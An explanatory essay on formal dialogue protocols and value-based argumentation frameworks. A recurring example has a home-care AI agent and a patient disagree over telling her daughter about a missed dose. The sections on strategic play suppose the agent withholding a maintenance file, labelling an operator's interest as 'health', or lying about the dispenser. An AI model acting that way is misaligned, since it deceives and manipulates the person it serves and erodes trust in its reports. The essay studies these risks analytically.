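# Formal dialogue protocols for settling value disagreements between humans and AI agents

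## What is a dialogue protocol, and what is a value disagreement?

A formal dialogue protocol is a set of rules that determine what each party to a conversation may say at each point, what saying it commits them to, who speaks next, and when and how the conversation ends. Modern philosophers wrote such rules to study bad arguments, especially circular ones. Starting in the early 1990s, computer scientists adopted them for models of legal procedure, tutoring programs, and communication between software agents. Some researchers now propose using them for value disagreements between people and AI systems.

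Suppose a patient lives at home with the help of an AI care agent. One morning the agent sees a missed dose in the log of her pill dispenser and proposes to tell her daughter. The patient objects that her medicines are private and that she does not want her daughter watching over them. Neither has made a logical error, and the patient may even agree that she missed the dose. A protocol would set what each of them may say next, what each has to answer for, and when the dialogue ends, but it would not settle who is right.

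### The parts of a protocol

Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, describes these systems as games in which each contribution is a move and the protocol is the set of rules. The rules define which moves are legal, but playing well depends on each party's strategy. Five moves recur in most systems, under various names, and many designers add a move for asking a plain question.

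| Move | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's commitment store | Usual replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim p | Asserts p | Adds p | Why p, claim not-p, concede p |
| Why p | Asks for grounds for p | None | Argue for p, retract p |
| Argue p since q | Offers q as a ground for p | Adds q, and in some systems p | Why q, concede q, in some systems a counterargument |
| Concede p | Admits p | Adds p | None |
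| Retract p | Withdraws p | Removes p | None |

A party's commitment store is the public list of what it has claimed or conceded and not taken back. Suppose the agent claims that the daughter should know, and the patient asks why. The agent argues that the log shows a missed dose and that missed doses can make the patient ill. The patient concedes the log entry but claims that the matter is private. Her store now contains the log entry and her claim about privacy, while the agent's contains its original claim and the two reasons it gave. Since the log entry is in both stores, neither party needs to argue about it again, and anyone who reads the record later can see that the disagreement was not about the log.

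In Prakken's notation, a protocol is a function P that takes d, the sequence of moves so far, together with any background facts the parties are not allowed to dispute. It returns P(d), the set of legal next moves. The dialogue is over when P(d) is empty.

Turn-taking rules determine who moves next. Some protocols pass the turn after every move, so under these the patient could not concede the log entry and raise privacy in the same turn. Ending rules need care because a stubborn party could prolong the dialogue by answering every reason with another "why". Prakken notes that to prove a dialogue will end, designers generally have to require that its arguments draw their premises from the agreed background or from what the parties already believe. Outcome rules determine the dialogue's result, which might be a winner and a loser, a decision, or a division of resources.

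A party can be committed to a claim it does not believe. McBurney and Parsons (2009), in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, quote the philosopher Charles Hamblin's description of the commitment store as "a kind of persona of beliefs" that need not match the party's real ones. Prakken's example is an accused person who publicly maintains his innocence while knowing that he is guilty. This separation has a practical advantage, because if the rules refer only to what the parties have said, an outsider can check every move against the transcript. Some protocols give up this advantage by letting an agent claim only what its own internal beliefs support, so nobody can tell a legal claim from an illegal one without looking inside the agent. Prakken reports the disagreement over whether such requirements belong in the protocol at all. They are close to useless to an auditor who has only the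 record.

The argumentation theorists Walton and Krabbe used "commitment" more broadly, to mean an obligation to follow a course of action. If the agent promises not to ring the daughter, the commitment store can record the promise, but someone would have to check the phone records to see whether the agent kept it.

### Hamblin's and Mackenzie's games

Medieval logicians played regulated disputation games. The modern study starts with Hamblin's book *Fallacies* (1970), which defines a dialectical system as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues" (quoted in *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'*, 2010). Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, describes one of Hamblin's small systems. Two players, White and Black, take turns, and a running record lists each player's commitments. A player asked "Why A?"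 may answer with a statement B together with "if B then A", or may disown A.

Walton applies the idea to a dispute over a garden rake. Alfred says that Bob stole it, and cites a witness. Dana points out that the witness has lied in the past. Instead of answering, Alfred demands that Dana show that Bob did *not* steal it, but this backfires because Bob has a bill of sale. The rules in force determine whether Alfred may make that demand. The home-care dispute raises the same question. Somebody has to decide whether the agent must give a reason for telling the daughter or the patient must give a reason for keeping it from her, and that decision favours one of them from the start.

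Mackenzie designed the game DC (1979) to prevent circular arguments. Mackenzie took silence to mean consent, so in DC a claim enters the hearer's commitment store as well as the speaker's and stays there until the hearer objects. *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"* (Yuan, Moore and Grierson, 2003) reports a test of an amended version, in which two programs, Simon and Chris, argued about capital punishment with an automatic referee. The programs picked at random from the candidate moves that their strategy modules generated. In four transcripts they made 258 legal moves, 19 of which the researchers judged fallacious. The referee intervened 35 times, and the researchers judged 24 of those rulings wrong.

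One fault is that the rule copies a speaker's statements into the listener's store of commitments. In one dialogue, Simon said that capital punishment was acceptable and Chris said that it was not. Simon then demanded that Chris resolve the contradiction in his own commitments, although half of it was Simon's statement, copied there by the rule. Yuan and colleagues proposed a revised game, DE, in response. In the home-care case the same rule would do harm, since a tired patient who didn't challenge the agent's remark would be recorded as agreeing that her daughter should know. According to Prakken, later designers mostly kept some of Mackenzie's moves and left out the rest.

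### Six types of dialogue

Mackenzie defined neither an ending nor an outcome for DC, so the purpose of the dialogue is left open. *Commitment in Dialogue* (Walton and Krabbe, 1995) addresses this question and distinguishes six types of dialogue. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reproduces the classification, which is paraphrased below in plainer words.

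| Type | Starting situation | Each party's aim | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Points of view conflict | Win the other over | Resolve the conflict by argument |
| Negotiation | Interests conflict, but the parties need each other's cooperation | Get the best terms for oneself | Make a deal |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Find a proof or knock one down | More knowledge, and agreement on it |
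| Deliberation | Something has to be done | Influence the outcome | Reach a decision |
| Information-seeking | One party lacks information | Obtain, pass on, display or hide what one knows | Spread the knowledge |
| Eristic (a quarrel) | Antagonism | Hit the other party and look good to onlookers | A provisional way of living with each other |

McBurney and Parsons object to the idea of a shared goal because only participants have goals, and a participant may enter a negotiation to delay a deal or gather information. They prefer to speak of the participants' goals and the dialogue's outcome. This matters for a care agent because its operator may have purposes that cannot be learned from the patient or the transcript.

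*Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) adds five types from later work to the six, including dialogues in which one party commands or teaches the other. Ordinary conversations also mix the types freely.

### Facts, values, rankings and interests

Which type of dialogue suits a dispute depends on what the parties disagree about. In *Try To See It My Way*, Bench-Capon begins with easy disputes, where one side lacks a fact or has not followed an inference, and someone can settle the matter by supplying it. His example of a hard dispute is the rate of income tax. Both sides may accept that a higher rate reduces inequality and a lower one encourages enterprise, but still want different rates because one side values equality more and the other values enterprise more.

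In Bench-Capon's *Agreeing to Differ*, the typical argument for an action has the form "in circumstances C, do A, because doing A would promote some good G." For the care agent, C is the missed dose, A is telling the daughter, and G is the patient's health. An opponent can attack any of these parts, and which part they attack matters a great deal.

The patient might say that she took the tablet from a spare packet, or that her daughter would worry but do nothing useful. Those are disagreements about facts, including facts about consequences. Greenwood, Bench-Capon and McBurney's *Structuring Dialogue Between the People and Their Representatives* sorts such cases by the parties' initial views. If neither has a view, the dialogue is an inquiry. If only one has a view, the other can seek information. If they hold opposite views, one must persuade the other.

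She might instead deny that a consideration counts at all. Suppose the agent adds that the news would reassure her daughter, and she answers that her daughter's peace of mind has no place in decisions about her own medicines. This is a disagreement about which values matter. It seems to call for persuasion about the value itself, since there is little sense in weighing a value that one party doesn't accept. Bench-Capon mentions this possibility but sets it aside by assuming that every value in play has some force for everybody, which is a large assumption to make about a machine and a patient who have never discussed the matter.

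Probably more often, both sides recognise health and privacy as values but rank them differently. Persuasion can still work, but Bench-Capon observes that the speaker has to argue from the listener's ranking. The agent might point out that one call now would spare her a home visit by a nurse, which she would find more intrusive. If no such argument exists and she will not change her ranking, they may disagree indefinitely, but someone has to decide today what to do about the daughter. Deliberation fits that situation better because, as Walton and Macagno note, someone with authority can end it by making a decision even if the parties have not agreed.

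Two parties' interests can conflict even if neither thinks the other is mistaken. For example, the company that runs the agent may want fewer emergency call-outs, while the patient may want fewer interruptions. Negotiation is the natural type of dialogue for such conflicts. In Greenwood and colleagues' tables, it does not appear when the parties are discussing a single action, but it does when they are discussing two and one party wants both while the other wants neither. The parties have little to trade if the only question is whether to tell the daughter about this one dose, but if they are also discussing an evening reminder, the patient can accept the reminder in return for silence about the dose.

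People also bargain over differences of opinion when they have given up on convincing each other. *Splitting a Difference of Opinion* (van Laar and Krabbe, 2018) describes the result as settling a difference instead of resolving it. Each side accepts a second-best outcome to avoid lasting conflict, and may keep its opinion. If a record contains only the word "agreed", readers can't tell whether the difference was settled or resolved.

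The wording of a dispute may not show what kind of disagreement it is. "It's none of her business" could mean that nothing worth reporting happened, that the daughter's feelings don't count, that privacy comes first, or that the patient would like something in exchange. According to Greenwood and colleagues, a structured dialogue can help the parties find exactly where they differ, even if they still disagree.

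### Arguments that attack arguments

Finding the point of difference requires a way to work out which arguments survive attacks from the others. The standard tool is the argumentation framework, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It consists of a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which, and it ignores what the arguments are about.

Three arguments from the home-care case are enough to show how it works:

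- **A.** The log shows a missed dose, which may harm the patient, so the agent should tell her daughter.
- **B.** She took the tablet from a spare packet, so she missed no dose.
- **C.** The spare packet is still sealed, so she took nothing from it.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. With only A and B, B would be accepted and A rejected. But nothing attacks C, so C is accepted and B is rejected. A then has no accepted attacker, so it is accepted again. Researchers call this reinstatement. In Dung's terms, a set of arguments defends A if, for every attacker of A, some member of the set attacks that attacker. A set is admissible if its members do not attack each other and the set defends each of them. Here {A, C} is the largest admissible set.

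The patient's real objection, D, is that her medicines are private, so the agent should not tell her daughter. A and D recommend incompatible actions, so each attacks the other. There are now two largest admissible sets, {A, C} and {C, D}. C, the argument about the sealed packet, is in both, so the factual question is settled either way. But the framework gives two defensible positions on whether to tell the daughter and no ground for choosing between them. Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks address this by letting an attack fail when the listener prefers the value its target promotes to the value the attacking argument promotes.

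Castagna and colleagues argue that computing the acceptable arguments in this way would give a chatbot's replies a more transparent rationale than a language model can, although they acknowledge that chatbots like ChatGPT outperform argumentation-based ones. In a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022), Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli proposes using the same tools for conversations about ethics between people and AI systems. She suggests that reasoning together could help with value alignment, which means getting AI systems to act on human values. Her chapter describes early work classifying arguments from an online debating site, but no trial with an AI system.

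Most of this theory was developed for human speakers, or for software agents whose designers gave them an explicit set of beliefs and a procedure for choosing moves. A language model comes with neither, but it can produce a fluent claim, concession or retraction on request. Would explicit rules make it easier to audit how a dispute like the one over the missed dose is handled? Do the rules still work when one of the parties is a language model?

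## How does a persuasion protocol decide who has made the case?

In a persuasion dialogue, a proponent defends a claim that an opponent doubts. The simplest way to find a winner is to wait until the opponent concedes the claim or the proponent retracts it. But then a party can avoid losing by never giving in, so the outcome depends on who holds out longer. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) instead defines a current winner at every point in the dialogue, based on which attacks are still unanswered.

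### Attacks and surrenders

After the opening move, every move replies to one earlier move by the other party, and it either attacks that move or surrenders to it. These are the legal replies:

| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim p | Why p | Concede p |
| Why p | Argue for p | Retract p |
| Argue A | Why q, where q is a premise of A; argue B, where B defeats A | Concede a premise of A, or its conclusion |
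| Concede p | None | None |
| Retract p | None | None |

The protocol's underlying logic defines when one argument "defeats" another. An argument can defeat another by supporting the opposite conclusion, denying a premise, or showing that the premises do not support the conclusion in this case. The logic may also require the attacking argument to be strong enough, which matters when values are involved.

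The table doesn't allow a reply that only asserts the opposite, so the patient can't answer "tell the daughter" with "don't tell her". She has to ask why, and then attack the reason she gets.

The moves change the commitment stores in the usual way. In this system, arguing adds the conclusion as well as the premises, since a counterargument may introduce a conclusion that nobody has claimed. The stores do not restrict what anyone may say in the basic system, but Prakken discusses two optional rules under which they do. One requires parties to keep their commitments consistent, and the other bars them from challenging anything they are committed to.

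Parties may return to an earlier move and try a different reply to it. They may not reply to their own moves, give the same reply to the same move twice, or attack a point they have already surrendered.

The format suits what Prakken calls "verbal struggles" better than it suits investigation. His example of a bad fit is a prosecutor who asks whether an alibi witness is a student and whether the day in question fell in the summer holiday, and only then points out that students are away in the summer. The early questions attack nothing, so the table does not include them. These rules would also prevent a patient from cornering the care agent this way.

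### In and out

Each claim, challenge or argument is either in or out. A move is in if the other party has surrendered to it or if every attacking reply to it is out. Otherwise it is out. A move with no replies is therefore in. The proponent is winning when the first move is in, and the opponent is winning when it is out. Conceding an argument's conclusion surrenders to the argument, but conceding one of its premises does not.

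Here is the dispute over the missed dose. Each of the first seven moves replies to the one before it, and m8 replies to m3.

| Move | Speaker | Content | After m6 | After m7 | After m8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | Agent | Claim: I should tell your daughter | Out | In | Out |
| m2 | Patient | Why? | In | Out | In |
| m3 | Agent | Argue: you missed a dose, and that endangers your health | Out | In | Out |
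| m4 | Patient | Why believe I missed a dose? | In | Out | Out |
| m5 | Agent | Argue: the dispenser's log shows it | Out | In | In |
| m6 | Patient | Argue: the log proves nothing, since someone reported the dispenser faulty | In | Out | Out |
| m7 | Agent | Argue: a technician had already fixed the fault | – | In | In |
| m8 | Patient | Argue: my medicines are private, so you should not tell her | – | – | In |

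The calculation works backwards from the unanswered moves. No move has attacked m6, so m6 is in and m5 is out. The only attack on m4 was m5, so m4 is in and m3 is out. Then m2 is in and m1 is out, so the agent has not made its case.

Adding m7 reverses the status of every earlier move. Nothing attacks m7, so it is in and m6 is out, which puts m5 in, m4 out, m3 in and m2 out. That leaves m1 in, so the agent is now winning. Prakken proves that every finite dialogue has exactly one such assignment. An endless chain of attacks would have two, because there would be no last move from which to start the calculation.

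At this point the patient has conceded nothing. Her store contains only her point about the faulty dispenser and the conclusion she drew from it. Prakken distinguishes "pure persuasion", in which the parties' final commitments determine the winner, from "conflict resolution", in which a party can lose without changing its position, as a defendant can in court. The status rule gives the second kind of result. If m1 is in, the agent has answered every objection so far, but the patient may be no more convinced than before.

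### The privacy argument

She now makes the objection she cared about from the start, a privacy argument (m8) that attacks m3 directly. Since m8 has no replies, it is in. The agent is still winning the argument about the log (m4 is still out), but m3 is in only if all its attackers are out. So m3 is out, m2 is in, and m1 is out again.

This assumes that m8 was legal. A counterargument has to defeat its target, and whether an argument from privacy defeats one from health depends on how the logic ranks the two values.

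If health ranks above privacy, m8 does not defeat m3, so the patient is not allowed to make the move. The agent wins, and the record of legal moves does not contain her real objection. If privacy ranks above health, m8 is legal and the agent can't answer it by repeating the argument from health. It has to challenge a premise of m8, find a stronger argument, or go back to m2 and offer another reason for telling the daughter.

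If the two values rank equally, each argument defeats the other. The agent can answer m8 by restating its argument from health, and the patient can answer that by restating her argument from privacy. The rules above let this continue indefinitely, because each restatement replies to a new move. Whoever spoke last is ahead, so the status of m1 depends only on when the parties stop, which is a poor result for a dispute about values.

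So the person who sets the ranking in the logic may settle the dispute before it begins. But if the logic allows arguments about priorities, the parties can dispute the ranking itself. Prakken works through an example in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, where the proponent answers a counterargument by arguing that one rule takes priority over another. In the home-care case, the agent could reply to m8 that health comes first for this medicine, since the patient's doctor considers even one missed dose dangerous. If that argument stands, m3 outweighs m8 and m1 is in again. The patient can then ask why she should believe that about the doctor, or argue for the opposite priority.

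### Relevance, turns and endings

Under the basic rules, a party may make any legal reply to any earlier move, so the dialogue can drift off topic. Prakken's stricter version adds a relevance rule: an attack is legal only if it changes the status of the first move, and a concession or retraction is legal only if an attack on the same move would have changed that status. The party that is currently losing has the turn. It may first concede or retract points, but it must then make an attack that puts it ahead.

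After m8 the agent is losing. Suppose it offers a pill count as further evidence of the missed dose. That would be a second reply to m4, which is already out, so m1's status would not change. The pill count is therefore irrelevant, and so illegal, however good the evidence is. Asking "Why are your medicines private from your daughter?" would be relevant, because it would put m8 out and m1 in.

A weaker relevance rule lets a party pursue several lines of attack in one turn. The patient could then raise the faulty dispenser and her privacy together, and the agent would have to answer both. Prakken suggests this rule for settings such as parliamentary debate, where the parties can't reply to each other immediately. It would also suit a patient who writes one long message in the evening.

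Prakken doubts that parties often run out of legal moves in real dialogues, because people can nearly always find another objection or ask "why" about another premise. Real dialogues end because the parties agree to stop or somebody stops them. One remedy he mentions for endless challenges is a third party who can shift the burden of proof, so that whoever challenges a statement has to argue against it.

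Under the strict rules, choosing when to end the dialogue can decide who wins. The turn passes only when the speaker has become the current winner, so whoever has just finished an effective turn is always ahead. The agent would win if its operator could end the dialogue after m7, and the patient would win if she could end it after m8. A protocol that reports the current winner therefore also needs a rule about who may end the dialogue, which the status rule does not supply.

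### When winning means that the claim is justified

The status rule uses only the replies. Another method is to collect everything the parties have said and have a reasoning program check whether the claim follows. Prakken proves that the two methods give the same result under certain conditions.

The proof first turns the dialogue into a set of arguments. The log entry in m5 supports a premise of m3, so the two moves combine into one argument that runs from the log to telling the daughter. The proof then removes any argument with an unanswered "why" against one of its premises. The remaining premises are the defended part of the record, and the proof uses every argument that could be built from them, including those nobody stated. It then applies grounded semantics, the most cautious of Dung's methods for finding acceptable arguments. This method accepts the arguments that nothing attacks,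 then the arguments that those defend, and so on until it can add no more.

By the correspondence result, the proponent is currently winning if and only if this calculation accepts an argument for the claim. After m7, nothing attacks the argument about the repair, so the method accepts it. The repair argument defends the agent's long argument against the one about the faulty dispenser, so the method accepts the long argument too. This agrees with m1 being in. Because of this correspondence, a reader who can follow the replies can work out the winner without reasoning software.

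The result holds provided that the dialogue is finite, nobody has surrendered anything, and the parties have made every counterargument that their public statements allow. In *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, Modgil proposes such dialogues for people and AI systems reasoning together about ethics, and describes the last condition as the assumption that the parties "play logically perfectly".

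Surrenders are banned because a party can concede a winning position. If the patient gets tired and concedes that her daughter should know, m1 is in, regardless of the arguments.

The demand for perfect play is harder to meet. Suppose that in m5 the agent gives the time of the log entry as eight o'clock last night, and in m7 it says that the technician came at seven this morning. Together, these statements imply that the dispenser made the entry while it was still faulty. That is a good reply to m7, and the patient needs no new information to make it. If she doesn't notice it, m1 stays in even though the public record no longer supports it. The protocol doesn't alert her to the missing argument, though a program with access to the record could look for it. Prakken uses an abstract case of the same form to show that the result fails without perfect play.

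Some stricter rules can prevent a party from using an argument that would help its case. If a protocol allows only one reply to each move, a party may discover an argument against an early move after using up its only reply there. Prakken considers such protocols potentially unfair for this reason. The rule that commitments must stay consistent can also block an argument. In one of Prakken's examples, the proponent supports a premise with a statement s and, when challenged, switches to different support without withdrawing s. Later the proponent needs an argument that assumes s is false. The consistency rule forbids that argument unless the proponent retracts s, and the relevance rule forbids the retraction, so the proponent loses even though the claim is justified.

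The result is even harder to apply to value disputes. If health and privacy rank equally, each argument is always available as a reply to the other, so no finite dialogue can contain all the replies and the result never applies. Grounded semantics would accept neither argument, so the agent would have failed to justify its claim, as would the patient if she had opened by claiming that the agent should keep quiet. Modgil notes that most frameworks take value orderings as fixed. Modgil had designed a protocol for arguing about the orderings themselves, but the matching correspondence result was then still a conjecture.

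### Withholding an argument

Perfect play concerns only the arguments that the parties could build from their public statements, so a party can play perfectly and still withhold decisive information.

Suppose the patient has never heard about the faulty dispenser, but the agent has access to a maintenance file that contains the report and no record of a repair. If the agent doesn't mention the file, the dialogue stops at m5 with m1 in. The correspondence result still holds, because what the parties said justifies the claim. If the file were added to the record, m1 would be out. Being justified by what was publicly said is thus a much weaker property than being justified by what the parties knew, and the agent controls much of the gap between them by choosing what to disclose.

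The patient may also have something to hide. Perhaps a hospital told her to stop the tablets before a procedure that she has not mentioned to anyone. Saying so would defeat m3, but it would reveal something she wants to keep private, so she may prefer to lose.

Disclosure can also give the other side an argument. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) uses an example from a murder inquiry. The police have found the suspect's identity card near the scene, and he says that someone stole it. Later he offers the alibi that he was at facility A. Nobody can enter facility A without an identity card, so the alibi gives the prosecutor a new argument, that the suspect still had his card.

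Governatori and colleagues show with two small cases that no general policy, such as always saying as little as possible, is safe. Both cases assume a logic that draws no conclusion when two equally strong arguments conflict. In a home-care version of the first case, the agent has two arguments for telling the patient's daughter. One is that a missed dose is reason enough. The other is that the patient's repeated calls to the pharmacy show that she is confused, and that confusion is a reason to tell the daughter. The patient's only counterargument is that a confused patient needs a medical assessment, and that because a doctor's visit is already arranged, the agent should tell nobody yet. If the agent mentions only the missed dose, it wins because she lacks a premise for her counterargument. If it also argues that she is confused, it supplies that premise and loses.

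In the second case the agent has to say more. The patient can argue that she felt sick, so skipping the tablet was reasonable, and that the doctor phoned last night, so the matter is in hand and her daughter needn't know. If the agent mentions only the missed dose, her argument blocks its claim. If the agent adds that the doctor phoned to tell her to keep taking the tablets, it undermines her statement that skipping was reasonable, and its claim stands.

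### What strategic play costs

A party with n private arguments has 2ⁿ selections it could disclose. *Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) proves that deciding whether any of them would win the current turn is NP-complete. Checking a proposed selection is quick, but no known method finds a winning one quickly in every case. The proof encodes a standard logic puzzle in a dialogue. Each private argument sets one variable to true or false, and the claim succeeds exactly when the chosen settings solve the puzzle. The same result holds under grounded semantics.

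Planning a whole dialogue is probably harder still. Finding a strategy that is sure to win is PSPACE-complete, even for a party that knows all its opponent's arguments. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and most researchers think they are harder.

These results apply to a simpler game than Prakken's. Governatori and colleagues leave out "why" moves because every argument already includes its support. They also do not allow retractions, although they note that allowing them would not make choosing a move any easier. A party may put forward several arguments at once, but its move must change the status of the disputed claim, much as under Prakken's relevance rule.

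The hardness results offer very little protection against manipulation in a dispute like this one, because they describe the worst case as the number of arguments grows. With ten private arguments there are 1,024 possible selections, and a computer can try them all in a moment if it has a fair idea of how the patient will answer. With forty there are about a trillion, but few disputes over a tablet involve that many arguments. The patient has to choose what to reveal without a computer's help.

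A rule requiring each party to disclose what it has would be hard to enforce. Governatori and colleagues point out that even the more modest duty to move whenever one has an effective move is hard to enforce while the arguments are private. They also don't think that withholding is always dishonest, because a party who keeps an argument back does not know what the other side has, and so cannot know which arguments would survive if everything were in the open. That defence seems weaker for an agent that is supposed to be acting for the patient. Their survey considers representatives who serve somebody else's interests. In the murder case, a prosecutor's representative who had taken a bribe could leave out the accusation that prompted the alibi, and the suspect's lie would never come to light.

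Building honesty into the protocol also has drawbacks. Prakken examines a system by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud in which agents may assert only what they can support from their own beliefs and the other side's public commitments, and must accept claims on a similar basis. Suppose the agent believes the log and claims that the patient missed a dose. The patient believes the log is wrong but has no argument that she took the tablet. The rules count the agent's claim itself as support for the conclusion that she missed it, so she must concede before the agent mentions the log, which she could have disputed. Prakken's simple repair is to have each party reason only from its own beliefs and commitments, but nobody could check that from a transcript.

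Repeated dealings may do more to discourage lying. Governatori and colleagues report earlier work in which the probability that an opponent catches a lie approaches one as the parties play more games. A care agent talks to the same patient every morning, so if it lied about the dispenser, its statements would in principle eventually contradict each other or the facts. Withholding arguments is harder to discourage. In the one-shot game that the survey describes, where all parties disclose their arguments simultaneously, disclosing everything is the best strategy only in very restrictive circumstances.

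## How can a protocol represent a disagreement about values?

In Prakken's protocol, the patient could bring up her privacy only if the underlying logic ranked it at least as high as health, and she might never learn what the ranking was. A protocol can make the ranking explicit by requiring every argument for an action to name the value it promotes, and by stating whose ranking determines which attacks succeed.

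### Arguments that name a value

In Walton's template for practical argument, someone has a goal G, doing A is enough to achieve G, and so they should do A. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Computational Representation of Persuasive Argument*, point out that "goal" is ambiguous. Their example is a traveller who takes the 2.30 train to London to say goodbye to a friend. The traveller might give the reason for the trip as being in London by 4.30, seeing the friend, or friendship. Someone who only wants to be in London could drive instead, someone who wants to see the friend could go straight to the airport, and someone acting out of friendship might only need to phone and apologise.

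They therefore split the goal into parts. In the care agent's version, the log shows a missed dose (the circumstances), so the agent should tell the daughter (the action). She will then know about the missed dose (the new circumstances) and make sure her mother takes tonight's tablet (the goal), which protects her mother's health (the value).

Each part of the scheme can be challenged. *Value-based Argumentation* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2021) lists seventeen critical questions, which fall roughly into three groups.

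| What the question disputes | Critical questions | What the patient might say |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Are the circumstances true? Are they possible? Is the action possible? | "I took that tablet." |
| Consequences | Will the action have the stated consequences? Will they achieve the goal? Are the consequences possible? Is the goal? Could other people's actions change the result? Is there another way to get the same consequences, or the same goal? | "She'll worry, but she won't come round." |
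| Values | Does the goal promote the value? Is there another way to promote it? Does the action have side effects that harm this value, or another? Does it promote a different value? Does it rule out an action that would? Is the value legitimate? | "It would cost me my privacy." |

Atkinson and colleagues turned an earlier list of sixteen questions into a protocol called PARMA, which has separate moves for stating and denying each part of the argument. The patient can deny the circumstances without disputing the value, or accept everything the agent predicts and add that telling her daughter would also harm her privacy. If the agent rejects a denial, the protocol records a disagreement on that point.

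The protocol also needs moves for asking about missing parts of an argument, because people often leave the value out. Atkinson and colleagues give the example "We should invade Iraq to depose Saddam". Someone who replies that Saddam has no weapons of mass destruction may be refuting a reason the speaker never had. The omission can help the speaker, because listeners may supply their own value. A care agent that says only "I should let your daughter know" has the same advantage until the patient asks for its reason.

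The last question in the table is whether a value is legitimate. In the formal version, denying this means denying that the value belongs to the set of values in use, so the dispute is about how the problem was set up. According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon, researchers generally choose that set when they formulate the problem. Some have borrowed from psychology, for instance Maslow's hierarchy of needs, but many write a new list each time. If the operator's list includes health and family contact but not privacy, the patient cannot state her real objection.

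The wording of the questions also matters. Modgil describes a system that helped clinicians argue about which patients should receive donated organs. General-purpose schemes gave people too little guidance in writing arguments, so the system needed schemes written specifically for medical actions and their safety.

### Value-based frameworks

Once the arguments have values, a rule has to determine which attacks succeed. Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, adds three things to Dung's set of arguments and attacks: a set of values V, a function val that gives each argument one value, and a set of audiences P. An audience is a ranking of the values, so two people with the same ranking are the same audience. The central definition is:

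*Argument A defeats argument B for audience a if and only if A attacks B and a does not prefer val(B) to val(A).*

An attack also succeeds if both arguments promote the same value, or if the audience has no preference between the two values. To find what an audience should accept, one deletes the attacks that fail for that audience and looks for the largest admissible set, as in Dung's framework. There is exactly one such set if the audience ranks all the values and no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments that promote the same value.

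An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, subjectively acceptable if at least one does, and indefensible if none does. "Objectively" here refers only to agreement across value rankings, given a fixed set of arguments and attacks, and not to moral truth.

In the home-care case, *Tell* promotes health, *Don't tell* promotes privacy, and the two arguments attack each other. If health ranks first, the attack on *Tell* fails and *Tell* wins. If privacy ranks first, *Don't tell* wins. Both arguments are subjectively acceptable and neither is objectively acceptable, so the framework shows that the disagreement is about how to rank health and privacy but does not determine which ranking to use.

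The patient now adds a factual argument, *Log wrong*, that she took the tablet and the dispenser failed to record it. This attacks *Tell*, and nothing attacks *Log wrong* yet. Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank first, because letting a preference override a fact would be wishful thinking. The agent's concern for her health cannot make it true that she missed a dose.

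| Ranking | Accepted at first | Successful attacks after *Log wrong* | Accepted now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact, health, privacy | *Tell* | *Log wrong* defeats *Tell*; *Tell* defeats *Don't tell* | *Log wrong*, *Don't tell* |
| Fact, privacy, health | *Don't tell* | *Log wrong* defeats *Tell*; *Don't tell* defeats *Tell* | *Log wrong*, *Don't tell* |

In the first row, *Tell* could still defeat *Don't tell*, but *Log wrong* defeats *Tell*, which reinstates *Don't tell*. Both audiences now accept *Don't tell*, so it is objectively acceptable. The agent can still believe that health matters more than privacy. It only has to accept that health gives it no reason to call the daughter about this dose.

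This works because *Tell* depends entirely on the missed dose. If the agent had also seen the patient stumble that morning, it could make a second argument from health that *Log wrong* does not attack, and the two rankings would again give different results.

It also requires that the fact be undisputed. Suppose the agent replies that the log is right. The two factual arguments attack each other and neither outranks the other, so each ranking allows two positions, one for each view of the log. *Don't tell* is accepted in three of the four combinations of ranking and view. The exception is an audience that trusts the log and puts health first, which may describe the agent. Bench-Capon lets the person being persuaded resolve such doubts however they like, so an argument is sure to persuade only if it is accepted whichever way they resolve them. He advises either fixing the facts when setting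 up the problem or settling factual disputes before arguing about values.

Giving facts priority creates an incentive to label arguments as facts. "The log has no entry for last night" is a fact, but "your daughter needs to know" is not. If an agent labelled the second as a fact, no argument from privacy could defeat it. Value labels can also be misused. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example of a debate over speed cameras, critics may suspect that the government's real aim is to save money rather than lives. Similarly, a care agent could label an argument "health" when its operator mainly wants fewer call-outs. In Bench-Capon's framework the val function is fixed, so the parties can't dispute such a label. Verheij (2013), in *Arguments about Values*, proposes a formal language in which they can argue about whether accepting an argument promotes or demotes a value.

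### Agreeing for different reasons

Audiences can also agree without any help from facts. Bench-Capon uses a case from legal philosophy in which Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, enters Carla's house and takes some of hers. There are four arguments, each of which attacks the one before it:

- **Necessity** (life): Hal may take the insulin to save his life.
- **Ownership** (property): taking it infringes Carla's property rights.
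- **Compensation** (property): if Hal pays her back, he has not infringed them.
- **Poverty** (life): nobody should die for being too poor to pay, so Hal need not pay.

An audience that ranks life first accepts Necessity because an argument from property cannot defeat it. For an audience that ranks property first, Ownership could defeat Necessity, but Compensation defeats Ownership, and Poverty is too weak to defeat Compensation. So both audiences agree that Hal may take the insulin but disagree about whether he has to pay. In Dung's framework, where every attack succeeds, adding Poverty would make Necessity indefensible.

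Such agreement lets a person and an AI agent settle on what to do without first agreeing on what matters most. But a new objection can undo it. If someone objects that Hal endangered Carla's own life, audiences that put life first stop accepting Necessity until someone adds that she has plenty of insulin.

Checking every ranking also takes much more work as the number of values grows, because three values have six possible rankings and ten have more than 3.6 million. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that deciding whether some ranking makes an argument acceptable is NP-complete in general. They expect most disputes to involve only a few values, which seems right for a dispute about a missed dose.

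### Arguing about the ranking

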